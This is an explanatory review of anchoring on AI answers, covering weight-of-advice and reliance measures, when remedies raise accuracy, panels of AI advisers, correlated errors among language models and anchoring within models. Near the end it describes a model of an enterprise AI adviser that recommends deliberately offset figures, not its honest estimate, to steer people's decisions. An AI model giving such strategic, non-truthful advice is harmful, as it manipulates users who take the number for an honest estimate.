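# Reducing anchoring on AI answers: several sources, transparency and the ability to challenge

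## How an AI answer becomes an anchor, and how its pull is measured

Anchoring is people's tendency to make judgments close to a value they saw beforehand. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1970s, at first with numbers that had nothing to do with the question. AI systems now supply many of these values, such as a chatbot's answer, a risk score beside a defendant's name, or a tumour percentage next to a microscope image. People tend to stay near such an answer, sometimes even when they know enough to do better.

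Researchers, designers and lawmakers have proposed that people consult several sources, look at alternatives, read an explanation or a confidence figure, answer before they see the AI's answer, or have a practical way to dispute it. AI answers are usually useful, so with any of these remedies, people who become wary of the answers can end up rejecting right ones as well as wrong ones.

### The effect and its explanations

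*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes three heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that people use to judge uncertain quantities, including adjustment from an anchor. They thought these shortcuts saved effort and usually worked, but led to predictable errors. In their best-known demonstration, they rigged a wheel marked from 0 to 100 to stop at 10 or 65. Participants judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

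The anchoring index is the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by the gap between their anchors. For the wheel this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 would mean that the wheel had no influence, and an index of 1 that the estimates lay as far apart as the anchors. The result depends on which anchors the experimenter picks. *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) gives a rule for choosing them. A separate calibration group estimates each quantity without an anchor, and the 15th and 85th percentiles of its estimates become the low and high anchors for everyone else. This lets researchers pool questions about heights, prices and populations on one scale.

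Experts show the effect too. Real-estate agents who valued a house after reading a booklet with a high or low asking price had an anchoring index of 0.41, compared with 0.48 for business students with no experience of property. However, a few studies that made the anchor's randomness obvious, with a die or a spreadsheet's random-number button, found no anchoring. This may be because part of the classic effect comes from people taking the number as a hint. That possibility is much harder to rule out with an AI's answer, which really is a hint.

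Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor, move away from it, and stop too soon. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 upwards. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the right answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from the partial result, but by far too little. In later versions of this account, people stop as soon as they reach the near edge of the range they find plausible. These versions don't explain why an anchor already inside that range would affect estimates, since people would have no reason to adjust from it.

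A rival account, which psychologists call selective accessibility, attributes the distortion to memory. To decide whether the African share is above or below 65%, a person briefly considers that it might be 65% and recalls facts that would fit, such as the large number of countries in Africa. Those facts are still fresh when the person makes an estimate, and they influence it. On this view, people may search hard for an answer and still end up near the anchor, because the evidence they recall is skewed towards it.

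In the third account, people adjust too little because they make a reasonable trade-off between effort and accuracy. Each further step away from the anchor takes time and effort but improves the estimate less than the last, so it makes sense to stop when the next step isn't worth the effort, even if the resulting estimates are off on average. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to decisions made with AI in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. If people stop adjusting to save effort, more time should weaken the anchor's pull, but if the anchor limits what comes to mind, more time may achieve little unless people also see evidence for other answers.

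### An anchor that carries information

A number spun on a wheel is irrelevant to a question about the United Nations, so any influence it has on an estimate is an error. An AI's answer, however, is based on relevant data, and a person who ignored it completely would often do worse.

Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, draw a similar distinction within medicine. They discuss an experiment in which doctors read written cases, and a diagnosis suggested by the patient shifted the doctors' own. The shift could be anchoring, but it could also be confirmation bias, because a named disease, unlike an arbitrary number, gives the doctor a hypothesis. The doctor may then look for findings that fit it and discount those that do not. The two biases may need different remedies. A delay or a second reference point can weaken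 an arbitrary anchor, whereas a doctor who is confirming a hypothesis needs to look for evidence against it. The experimenters did not record what the doctors suspected before they read the patient's suggestion, so the final diagnoses do not show which bias occurred.

An AI's diagnosis is much more like the patient's suggestion than like the wheel, and much of what researchers call anchoring on AI may be confirmation of a hypothesis the AI supplied. Martínez and Martínez add that an anchor can also help, since clinicians who start from an explicit base rate (the frequency of a disease among comparable patients) estimate probabilities more accurately than those who neglect it.

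An early experiment with an algorithm's output as the anchor came from criminal justice, in the late 2010s. It used COMPAS, a program that many US state courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, read profiles of forty real defendants from Broward County, Florida, each with a COMPAS score, and then gave their own risk scores. The experimenters lowered every true COMPAS score by three points for one group and raised it by three for the other, within the limits of a scale that ended at 10. The first group's scores averaged 3.88 and the second group's 5.96. The two anchors for a defendant were never more than six points apart, so these averages imply an anchoring index of at least 0.35. The experimenters calculated an average index of 0.57 over the forty defendants.

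In a companion experiment, 225 workers predicted whether the defendants would reoffend, and the scores were genuine. Workers who saw no score were right in 54.2% of cases and workers who saw one in 51.0%, a difference that chance could explain. COMPAS alone was right in 65.0%. Seeing a genuine score therefore did not make workers more accurate, although altered scores had shifted ratings a long way in the first experiment. That shift was not necessarily all bias, because nobody had told those workers that the scores were false. Someone who believes a court's risk score is honest should move towards it, and the experiment contains no standard for how far.

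### Weight of advice

Where a person gives an estimate both without and with the advice, researchers can measure its influence case by case. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist judges that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI's figure of 80%, and settles on 60%. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. Staying at 40 would give 0, and adopting 80 would give 1. Values can also fall outside that range. Moving to 30 gives −0.25, and moving to 90 gives 1.25. When the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

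Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, gave this task to 28 pathology experts, most with more than fifteen years of experience. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in twenty image patches. Two weeks later they judged the same patches again, with the prediction of a working AI system on the screen. The predictions were very accurate for about half of the patches and had substantial errors for the rest. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the patches.

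The mean weight of advice was 0.51. It was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). A regression predicting the final estimate gave a coefficient of 0.55 for the expert's earlier estimate and 0.44 for the AI's figure. Experts with more experience changed their estimates less, and those who felt more confident while using the AI changed theirs more.

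Rosbach and colleagues describe this as a moderate degree of anchoring. Whether it was too much is another matter. If a person's errors and an AI's errors are independent and neither leans systematically high or low, the most accurate blend of the two gives the AI a weight of

s²(person) / (s²(person) + s²(AI))

where s is the typical size of each one's error. Equally good judges should therefore split the difference, which is a weight of 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half the person's, the best weight rises to 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. As Rosbach and colleagues themselves report, earlier research treats a weight of about 0.5 as reasonable for independent and well-meant advice, and finds that people usually move only about 0.3 of the way. Their 0.51 is high next to the habit and almost exactly in line with the recommendation. The stronger sign of trouble is that the experts also moved towards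 the AI, though less, in cases where its figure was further from the truth than their own first estimate had been.

The figure of 0.51 may also be somewhat inflated, because the study used a variant of the measure that ignores the direction of movement. To keep values between 0 and 1, this variant divides the size of the movement by that size plus the remaining distance to the advice. Suppose an expert ignores the AI, but their estimates vary by five points from one fortnight to the next. Their first estimate is 40 and the AI's figure is 50. If their second estimate is 45, the variant gives 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5. If it is 35, the variant gives 5/(15 + 5) = 0.25. The original measure would give 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel out. The study had no second round without AI, which would have shown how much of the movement was ordinary variation. The regression accounts for direction, so it is less affected,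 but a second look at the same tissue can also bring an expert closer to the truth, and so closer to an AI that is near the truth, without any influence from the AI.

AI advice can also reduce the average error while reversing more correct decisions than wrong ones. With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Treatment, however, often depends on whether a sample lies above or below 25% tumour cells, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert's estimate moved across that threshold to the AI's side. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these assessments and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 make up about 7% of all assessments, and the share was the same with and without the countdown.

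### Answer-first and AI-first designs

Calculating weight of advice requires the person's first estimate, and this has shaped how experiments across the field are designed. In an answer-first design, the person answers, then sees the AI's answer and may revise their own. In an AI-first design, the person sees the AI's answer from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people sort good AI advice from bad. Twenty used an answer-first design and four used an AI-first design (some used both).

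The preference for answer-first experiments is understandable, because only a first answer shows what the person would have said alone. But with most AI products, such as chatbots, users typically read the AI's answer before forming their own, so they have no first estimate to weigh against it. Having people answer first is also one of the proposed remedies for anchoring, so an answer-first experiment has already applied a remedy to every participant. It measures how advice influences people who have already taken a position, and their own number may act as an anchor too. The pull of an answer seen first could well be stronger. AI-first experiments measure that pull but lack an individual baseline, so researchers have to compare groups, as in the risk-score experiment, or count how often people agree with the AI. The pathology study combines features of both designs, with a baseline from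 two weeks earlier and the AI's figure in view during the second judgment.

Many tasks call for a choice between answers rather than a number, and for these researchers use the term reliance. Over-reliance is following wrong AI advice, under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis warn against inferring one from the other, since people can follow a system they distrust. They also find that counting how often people agree with the AI is a weak measure of reliance, because a person who agrees may already have had the same answer.

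Suppose a person makes a hundred yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in eighty of them. In those eighty, the person's final answer matches the AI's 76 times, a follow rate of 0.95. But in sixty of them the person already had the right answer, so only the other twenty test whether the person relies on the AI. The person switches to the AI's correct answer in sixteen of those twenty, and researchers call this share, 16/20 or 0.80, relative AI reliance. In the twenty decisions where the AI is wrong, the person makes the same mistake from the start in six. In the other fourteen, the person starts with the right answer, keeps it in six and gives it up in eight. The share of right answers kept, 6/14 or 0.43, is relative self-reliance. The person's final answer therefore matches the AI's wrong answer in fourteen of the twenty decisions, a follow rate of 0.70.

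The two relative measures isolate what the advice changed, but they require the person to answer once before seeing it. The follow rates of 0.95 and 0.70 also count cases where the person would have given the AI's answer anyway. However, researchers can calculate them with or without a first answer, and they are enough to work out how often the person ends up right.

### A model of the pull, and an objection to it

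Rastogi and colleagues offer a mathematical description of anchoring for choices between two options. It starts from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. A rational person, deciding whether a student will pass or fail a course, multiplies three ratios: the prior odds of a pass, the odds that the student's record contributes, and the odds that the AI's prediction contributes. If the product is above 1, the person predicts a pass. To represent bias, Rastogi and colleagues raise each ratio to a power:

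odds of a pass = (odds from the record)^α × (odds from the AI's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The person is rational when all three exponents equal 1. A γ above 1 represents confirmation bias, in which prior belief counts for too much. Distortions of α represent a selective reading of the record, and a β above 1 represents anchoring on the AI.

For example, suppose the prior odds are even and the student's record is six times as likely for someone who fails as for someone who passes, so it multiplies the odds of a pass by 1/6. An AI that is right 80% of the time predicts a pass, which contributes a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. With β = 1, the odds of a pass are 4/6, or 0.67, and the person rightly overrules the AI. With β = 1.5, the AI's factor is 4^1.5 = 8, the odds are 8/6, or 1.33, and the person accepts the AI's prediction. The decision changes when β exceeds about 1.3.

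The formula assumes that the record and the AI's output are independent evidence given the outcome. That is doubtful when the AI computed its prediction from the record the person is reading. The same facts then count twice, so a careful person would give the AI a β below 1.

Nobody can observe β directly, so Rastogi and colleagues measure anchoring by how often people agree with the AI, a rate that rises towards 100% as β grows. They add that this measure only makes sense for tasks where the person has some reason to disagree. But agreement also rises when people think more highly of the AI, and the economist Jason Collins objects on this point.

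In an experiment on how much time people need to move away from an AI's prediction, Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples for which that was true. On the full set of test data, it was right 66.5% of the time. After the researchers deliberately reversed some predictions, the ones participants saw in the test were right 58.3% of the time. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, argues that following advice is not a bias when one has good grounds to believe it is 85% accurate. In his view, the participants acted on a strong prior belief that the experimenters had planted, and their errors show that the information was bad, not that they were wrong to use it. He adds that adjustment can't be observed in a yes-or-no task, because a participant who disagrees with the AI may have moved away from an anchor step by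 step, or may simply defer unless something looks clearly off.

The model supports his main point. An AI that is 85% accurate contributes odds of 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and one that is 66.5% accurate contributes odds of about 2. A perfectly rational person who believes the AI is 85% accurate gives its prediction the same weight as a person who knows it is 66.5% accurate and has a β of 2.5, so both would agree with the AI at the same rate. Unless the experimenter knows what participants believe about the AI, he or she cannot tell from a high rate of agreement whether they were misinformed or anchored.

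Collins goes further and argues that the usual problem is too little anchoring. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI generally did worse than the better of the two working alone. He also re-analysed data from Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment on adjustable forecasts, where people's changes were at best neutral in the groups he describes. This is good evidence against a general campaign to make people trust AI less, but it does not quite show that people adjust too much. A team that does worse than its better member has relied on the AI too little if the AI is the better one, but too much if the person is, and the meta-analysis averages over both kinds of team.

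The wheel experiment shows that an uninformative number can pull people's estimates, at least when they do not take it for a hint. For AI advice, a convincing test of anchoring has to hold the information constant and change something else. Time pressure is an imperfect test of this kind. The pathologists saw the same AI with and without the countdown and moved further towards it under the countdown, but their unaided estimates were also less accurate then, so some extra weight on the AI may have been reasonable. A cleaner test gives two groups the same advice from the same AI, but one group sees it before committing to an answer and the other sees it after. Any difference between the groups must then come from the order, although it combines the pull of the AI's answer with the pull of people's own initial answers.

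### The test for every remedy

Designers of remedies do not have to wait for psychologists to settle the label. They need to know whether people end up right more often, and for a choice between two options the calculation is short. A person can be right in two ways: the AI is right and the person follows it, or the AI is wrong and the person rejects it. Write q for the probability that the AI is right. Then, as Rastogi and colleagues set out,

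accuracy = P(follow | AI right) × q + (1 − P(follow | AI wrong)) × (1 − q)

where P(follow | AI right) is the share of right advice that the person follows, and P(follow | AI wrong) the share of wrong advice. (When Rastogi and colleagues go on to make the follow rates depend on time, the printed formula lacks the "1 −" before the second follow rate. Taken literally, accuracy would then rise when people follow wrong advice.)

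In the hundred decisions above, the AI had q = 0.8, and the person followed it at a rate of 0.95 when it was right and 0.70 when it was wrong. The person's accuracy with the AI was 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82, slightly better than the AI alone (0.80) and better than the person alone (0.74). Anyone who looked only at over-reliance would still call for a remedy, because the person accepted seven in ten of the AI's wrong answers.

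Suppose a remedy makes the person more sceptical and lowers both follow rates by 0.10. Over-reliance falls from 0.70 to 0.60, which a report could present as a success, but accuracy becomes 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.76, six percentage points lower than before. A different remedy might help the person see which answers are wrong, lowering the follow rate by 0.30 for wrong advice and by only 0.02 for right advice. Accuracy is then 0.93 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.864.

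The dividing line follows from the equation. A fall in following wrong advice gains accuracy in proportion to 1 − q, and a fall in following right advice loses it in proportion to q. Accuracy rises only if

(fall in following wrong advice) / (fall in following right advice) > q / (1 − q)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. At q = 0.8 it is 4, so the remedy has to cut the acceptance of wrong answers by more than four times as much as the acceptance of right ones. At q = 0.9 it is 9. General scepticism cuts both equally, a ratio of 1, so it helps overall only when the AI is right less than half the time.

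| Accuracy of the AI (q) | Break-even ratio | If following wrong advice falls by 0.30, accuracy rises only if following right advice falls by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.075 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.033 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.016 |

A more accurate AI therefore makes it harder for a remedy to help, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones that people might reject. A result from one experiment may also not hold for a more accurate system. In one test by Rastogi and colleagues, the AI's predictions were right 58.3% of the time, so the break-even ratio was only 1.4. A remedy with a ratio of 2 would raise accuracy there but lower it with an AI that is right 80% of the time. Researchers often supply a weak AI, or plant errors in its output, so that there is enough over-reliance to study, and this favours remedies that make people reject more answers.

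Collins noticed a lack of selectivity in the same researchers' second experiment. Each condition that led participants to follow fewer wrong predictions also led them to follow fewer right ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

Outside the laboratory, the break-even ratio needs two adjustments. With more than two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong one may still pick another wrong one. If they then find the right answer only half the time, the gain from each rejection halves and the break-even ratio doubles, to 8 at q = 0.8. The ratio can also fall when some errors do more harm than others. Rosbach and colleagues explain that overestimating tumour cells can lead to a false-negative genetic test and misguided treatment, while underestimating them generally has less severe consequences. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the ratio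 at q = 0.8 drops from 4 to 4/3. A remedy that separates wrong answers from right ones fairly poorly can then be worth using, even though it leaves people right less often.

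## Consulting several AI systems

Someone who has read one AI's answer can ask another system the same question. If the two make unrelated errors, one will often be too high when the other is too low, so their average tends to be closer to the truth than either answer. If the answers differ, the person also learns that the first was only one possible answer. According to the selective-accessibility account of anchoring, a different answer may also remind them of facts that the first kept out of mind.

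The gain from averaging depends on how far the sources share their errors. Suppose each of n sources has a typical error σ, none leans systematically high or low, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their answers then has a typical error (its standard error) of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

This result comes from adding up the errors' variances and covariances. The n sources contribute σ² each, the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contribute ρσ² each, and averaging divides the total by n². With σ = 10 and five sources, the typical error is 4.5 if ρ = 0, but 8.2 if ρ = 0.6. Adding sources barely helps when errors are correlated, because only the second term under the root shrinks as n grows. Even a thousand sources would leave an error of 7.7. Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that all the sources share.

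For yes-or-no questions, a majority vote replaces the average. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such advisers, this rises to 83.7%.

### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how much of this gain people get. Each of 348 online workers in Japan made fifty yes-or-no predictions in one of three tasks, judging from a short profile whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. The experiment had an answer-first design, and each adviser's prediction came with a short explanation.

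In the main study, 260 participants had one, three or five advisers. Each adviser was right in 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while the participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average. The advisers were decision trees (small sets of branching rules) rather than chatbots, and all the trees in a task came from a single model trained on 500 cases.

With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. The number of advisers made no significant difference in the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

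These figures are well below the 78.4% and 83.7% that independent advisers would reach by majority vote. Part of the shortfall is presumably due to shared mistakes, which are likely among trees trained on the same cases. Participants also added to it by often keeping their own answers. In the dating task, copying one adviser every time would have given the right answer in 70% of cases, slightly more than the typical participant with three advisers achieved.

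The number of advisers had little effect on reliance. In the income task, for instance, participants who started with a wrong answer switched to correct advice 59% of the time with one adviser, 65% with three and 69% with five, differences that could be due to chance. Agreement among the advisers mattered much more. The table shows relative AI reliance (switching to the panel's right answer), then relative self-reliance (keeping a right answer when the panel is wrong). The second column is a calculation that assumes the advisers are independent, not a result of the experiment.

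| Advisers' vote | Majority right if errors were independent | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 70% | 0.59 / 0.49 | 0.36 / 0.73 | 0.42 / 0.56 |
| 2 to 1 | 70% | 0.46 / 0.60 | 0.31 / 0.75 | 0.37 / 0.65 |
| 3 to 0 | 93% | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.32 |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.22 / 0.84 | 0.24 / 0.67 |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | 0.80 / 0.51 | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.62 |
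| 5 to 0 | 99% | 0.99 / 0.20 | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.44 |

Tsuchiya and Baba identify conformity as one of two ways in which panels fail. When all three advisers were wrong about someone's income, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one adviser dissented. They also became more confident after a unanimous vote and less confident after a split one.

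Unanimity is good evidence that an answer is right. Three independent advisers, each 70% accurate, would all be right in 34.3% of cases and all wrong in 2.7%. To break even, a remedy that made people resist unanimous panels would therefore have to be almost 13 times as likely to make them reject a wrong answer as a right one. Shared errors lower this ratio, though probably not enough for general resistance to help. Tsuchiya and Baba note that following unanimous panels raised accuracy, because those panels were right more often than the participants.

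Participants also showed little sign of feeling social pressure. They rated the pressure from the AI between 1.1 and 1.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. Only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size showed a significant link between felt pressure and switching. In a second study, 88 more participants received advice from three AIs with photographs, names and a conversational tone. Neither accuracy nor reliance differed significantly from the plain panel. Many participants probably took agreement among the AIs as a sign that the answer was right.

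The other failure is confusion when the panel is almost evenly divided. After a vote of 3 to 2, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones in any task, whereas votes of 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 improved accuracy in all three. If the advisers were independent, opposing votes would cancel out, and a 3 to 2 majority would be as informative as a single adviser. But participants switched to the majority's correct answers only about half as often as participants with one adviser did. Some of this caution may have been sensible, since similar advisers probably split on the harder cases.

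Tsuchiya and Baba recommend that designers highlight minority views to make people reflect, but their data give this only limited support. They did not add dissenters at random, so the cases with split votes differed from those with unanimous votes and were probably harder. When a participant's first answer differed from the majority's, the final answer was right less often after a 2-to-1 vote than after a unanimous one: 51% compared with 57% for income, 47% with 53% for reoffending, and 48% with 57% for dating. Dissent made participants stick to their own answers more, but it did not clearly help them tell when those answers were right.

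### Second opinions and second anchors

Earlier experiments by Lu and colleagues used a simpler setup in which people saw an AI's recommendation together with a second opinion. According to Tsuchiya and Baba, this line of work studies how additional advice changes people's reliance on the recommendation they saw first, but does not directly address pressure to conform.

A second anchor can be something other than advice, such as a past score. In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2022) asked business students in South Korea to rate the credit of thirty companies on a twenty-grade scale. The students made a first estimate, saw an AI's rating, and could revise their estimate if they accepted the advice. In one experiment, 122 students made their first estimate from the company's data alone, while in the other, 135 students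 also saw the company's credit score from the previous year.

The students with last year's score were less responsive to the AI, accepting its advice in about 30% of ratings, compared with 36% among the students without the score. Both groups were more likely to accept advice when it was further from their own estimate, but each additional grade of distance raised the chance by about 5 percentage points with last year's score and 7 without it. Over the thirty ratings, the first estimates of students without the score also moved closer to the AI's ratings, while those of students with it moved further away.

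The regressions do not support the abstract's further claim that people with several anchors depend less on their own first estimates. Among students who accepted the advice, those whose first estimates were further from the AI's moved a smaller share of the way towards it. Lee and colleagues predicted that last year's score would weaken this tendency, but it was stronger among students who had the score. The second anchor therefore seems to have reduced the AI's influence without making people less dependent on their own first estimates. Last year's score may also have shaped those estimates, since it was on the screen when students made them.

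Diluting the AI's influence was not clearly helpful here either, because the AI was more accurate than the students, and those who moved closer to its rating ended up more accurate. Adding a second anchor without regard to its quality works like general scepticism, in that it weakens the AI's influence whether or not its answer is good.

### How often language models share their errors

People who consult several AI systems today usually use chatbots from different companies. These companies train their chatbots on much of the same public text, with similar methods.

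In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

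Models from the same company tended to share more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. People who consult only the best systems may therefore get less variety than they expect. Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers, much as a user might ask one chatbot to check another's answer. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct whenever they shared the mistake.

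Models sometimes give the same wrong answer because of the question, since a tempting wrong option would attract independent test-takers too. To allow for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing each pair of models with a baseline, estimated from the wrong answers of all the other models, for how often two wrong answers to the same question would match anyway. However, the cause of a shared mistake makes little difference to a user deciding whether to trust a consensus.

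When AI models make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, though a user may not know in advance which model is best. At least one of the fifteen models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. Asking several models may thus bring up the right answer even when a majority vote fails to select it, but the user then needs some way to recognise it, such as checking the law itself.

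*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) estimated the correlation used in the averaging formula for numerical forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three models reduces the typical error by only 8%, to √(0.77 + 0.23/3) = 0.92 times that of one model. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias.

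Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single oracle with some noise. The correlation alone does not establish this, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. For example, two models could make forecasts that are unrelated to each other and to the events, and that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of 0.04, so the two models' errors still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The correlation of 0.77 may therefore reflect the uncertainty of the future as much as shared misconceptions, but it does show that consulting all three models would have reduced the error very little.

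People can make different errors from AI systems, unless they have been reading the same chatbots' answers. Spiro tested for this influence using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The site's collective forecasts moved towards the language models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. This is weak reassurance, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and because Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. Their collective forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of any of the three models.

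### Anchors inside the models

Users can also make their sources less independent without noticing. If they paste one chatbot's answer into another and ask whether it is right, they give the second chatbot an anchor.

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) repeated the wheel experiment on six small, older language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and added variants with other questions and numbers. He calculated the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, then compared the average answer after a low and a high anchor. The higher anchor mostly raised the average, but the size of the effect varied greatly between models. He also cites Stureborg and colleagues, who found that a model's earlier ratings can influence its later ones, which is closer to what happens in a long conversation with a chatbot.

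Newer models vary in their susceptibility to anchors. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models factual questions with anchors that were 1.5 times too high or too low and were described as output from an unrelated random-number generator. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small anchoring indices when they answered directly. The much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.946, so its answers moved almost as far as the anchors did. GPT-6.1 Sol's result may be weak evidence of resistance to anchors, since preliminary tests suggested that it already knew many of the answers. Jhang also cites some earlier studies in which larger models and models that reason before answering were less susceptible, and one in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even after instructions to ignore the anchor.

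Neither Valencia-Clavijo nor Jhang used another AI's answer as the anchor. A model might reasonably give such an answer some weight, as a person might. But even a reasonable adjustment towards the first answer makes the second less independent, so users who want a separate opinion should ask the question in a new conversation, without including the first answer.

Jhang also tested a substitute for several sources that needs only one model, asking it for several estimates. Each model gave five estimates and rated how likely each was, and Jhang averaged them using those ratings as weights. Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell from 0.946 to 0.338, but that of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 0.039 to 0.197. These comparisons are descriptive and don't confirm an effect, but they give no reason to expect the method to help reliably. The model writes all five estimates in one response,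 so each can depend on those before it and on the same anchor in the prompt.

The order of the estimates may matter too. In a small pilot on probability problems written as stories, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 percentage points when it gave one estimate, 19.3 when it gave five in any order, and 7.3 when it first committed to a single estimate and then listed five in ascending order. The pilot had only four problems in each condition, so the technique needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

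### When one adviser allows for another

The advisers discussed so far answer without considering what the others might say. But a company that builds an advice system for its employees may know that many of them will also ask a personal chatbot, and it can estimate the chatbot's answer by asking it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models what such an adviser would do to bring the person's final decision to a particular target.

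In this model, the person takes a weighted average of their own prior estimate and the advice they receive. If the personal AI's recommendation is above the target, the adviser's best response is to recommend a figure below it, and vice versa. Suppose the right figure is 60, the person already believes it is 60, the personal AI gives 90, and the person weights all sources equally. If the adviser knows that the person will consult the personal AI, it should recommend 30, because (60 + 30 + 90)/3 = 60. If it knows that the person won't, it should recommend 60.

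The adviser has difficulty when it does not know whether the person will consult the personal AI. If the chance is one half, the adviser's best recommendation is about 51. The person then ends up at about 55 without the personal AI and 67 with it, and is wrong either way. In general, the adviser's remaining error is zero when people never or always consult the personal AI, and highest somewhere in between. The error also grows with the weight people give to the personal AI.

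Liu and Sinchaisri then ran a forecasting game with 69 participants, who played city managers and received preset numbers labelled as advice from an enterprise AI or a personal AI. When both appeared on the screen, participants' final forecasts reflected a weight of about 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. This suggests that people combine sources, with their own first answer remaining one of the anchors.

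People are less consistent about seeking a second source. In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten, partly because many ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it. Recommending that people consult several systems may therefore have little effect if doing so takes even a small effort.

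In the last part of the game, the enterprise AI's and personal AI's figures sometimes missed the true outcome by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their average was exactly right. This is the extreme case of the averaging formula, with two sources and ρ = −1. Participants' average error was 24.9 with these offsetting figures and 30.3 with ordinary advice, but the difference of 5.5 is too imprecise to show that offsetting helped (the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5). The errors did not fully cancel because participants kept some weight on their own first forecasts and weighted the two AIs unequally.

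The offsetting figures also required knowledge of the true outcome, which a real adviser would not have. A real adviser would steer people towards its own estimate or towards whatever suited the organisation that runs it, since the model allows either target. Liu and Sinchaisri did not tell participants that the enterprise AI's figures were offsetting another source. Someone who doesn't know this could easily mistake the gap between two systems for honest disagreement about the facts, when one of the numbers is not an estimate.

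## Showing alternatives and opposing arguments

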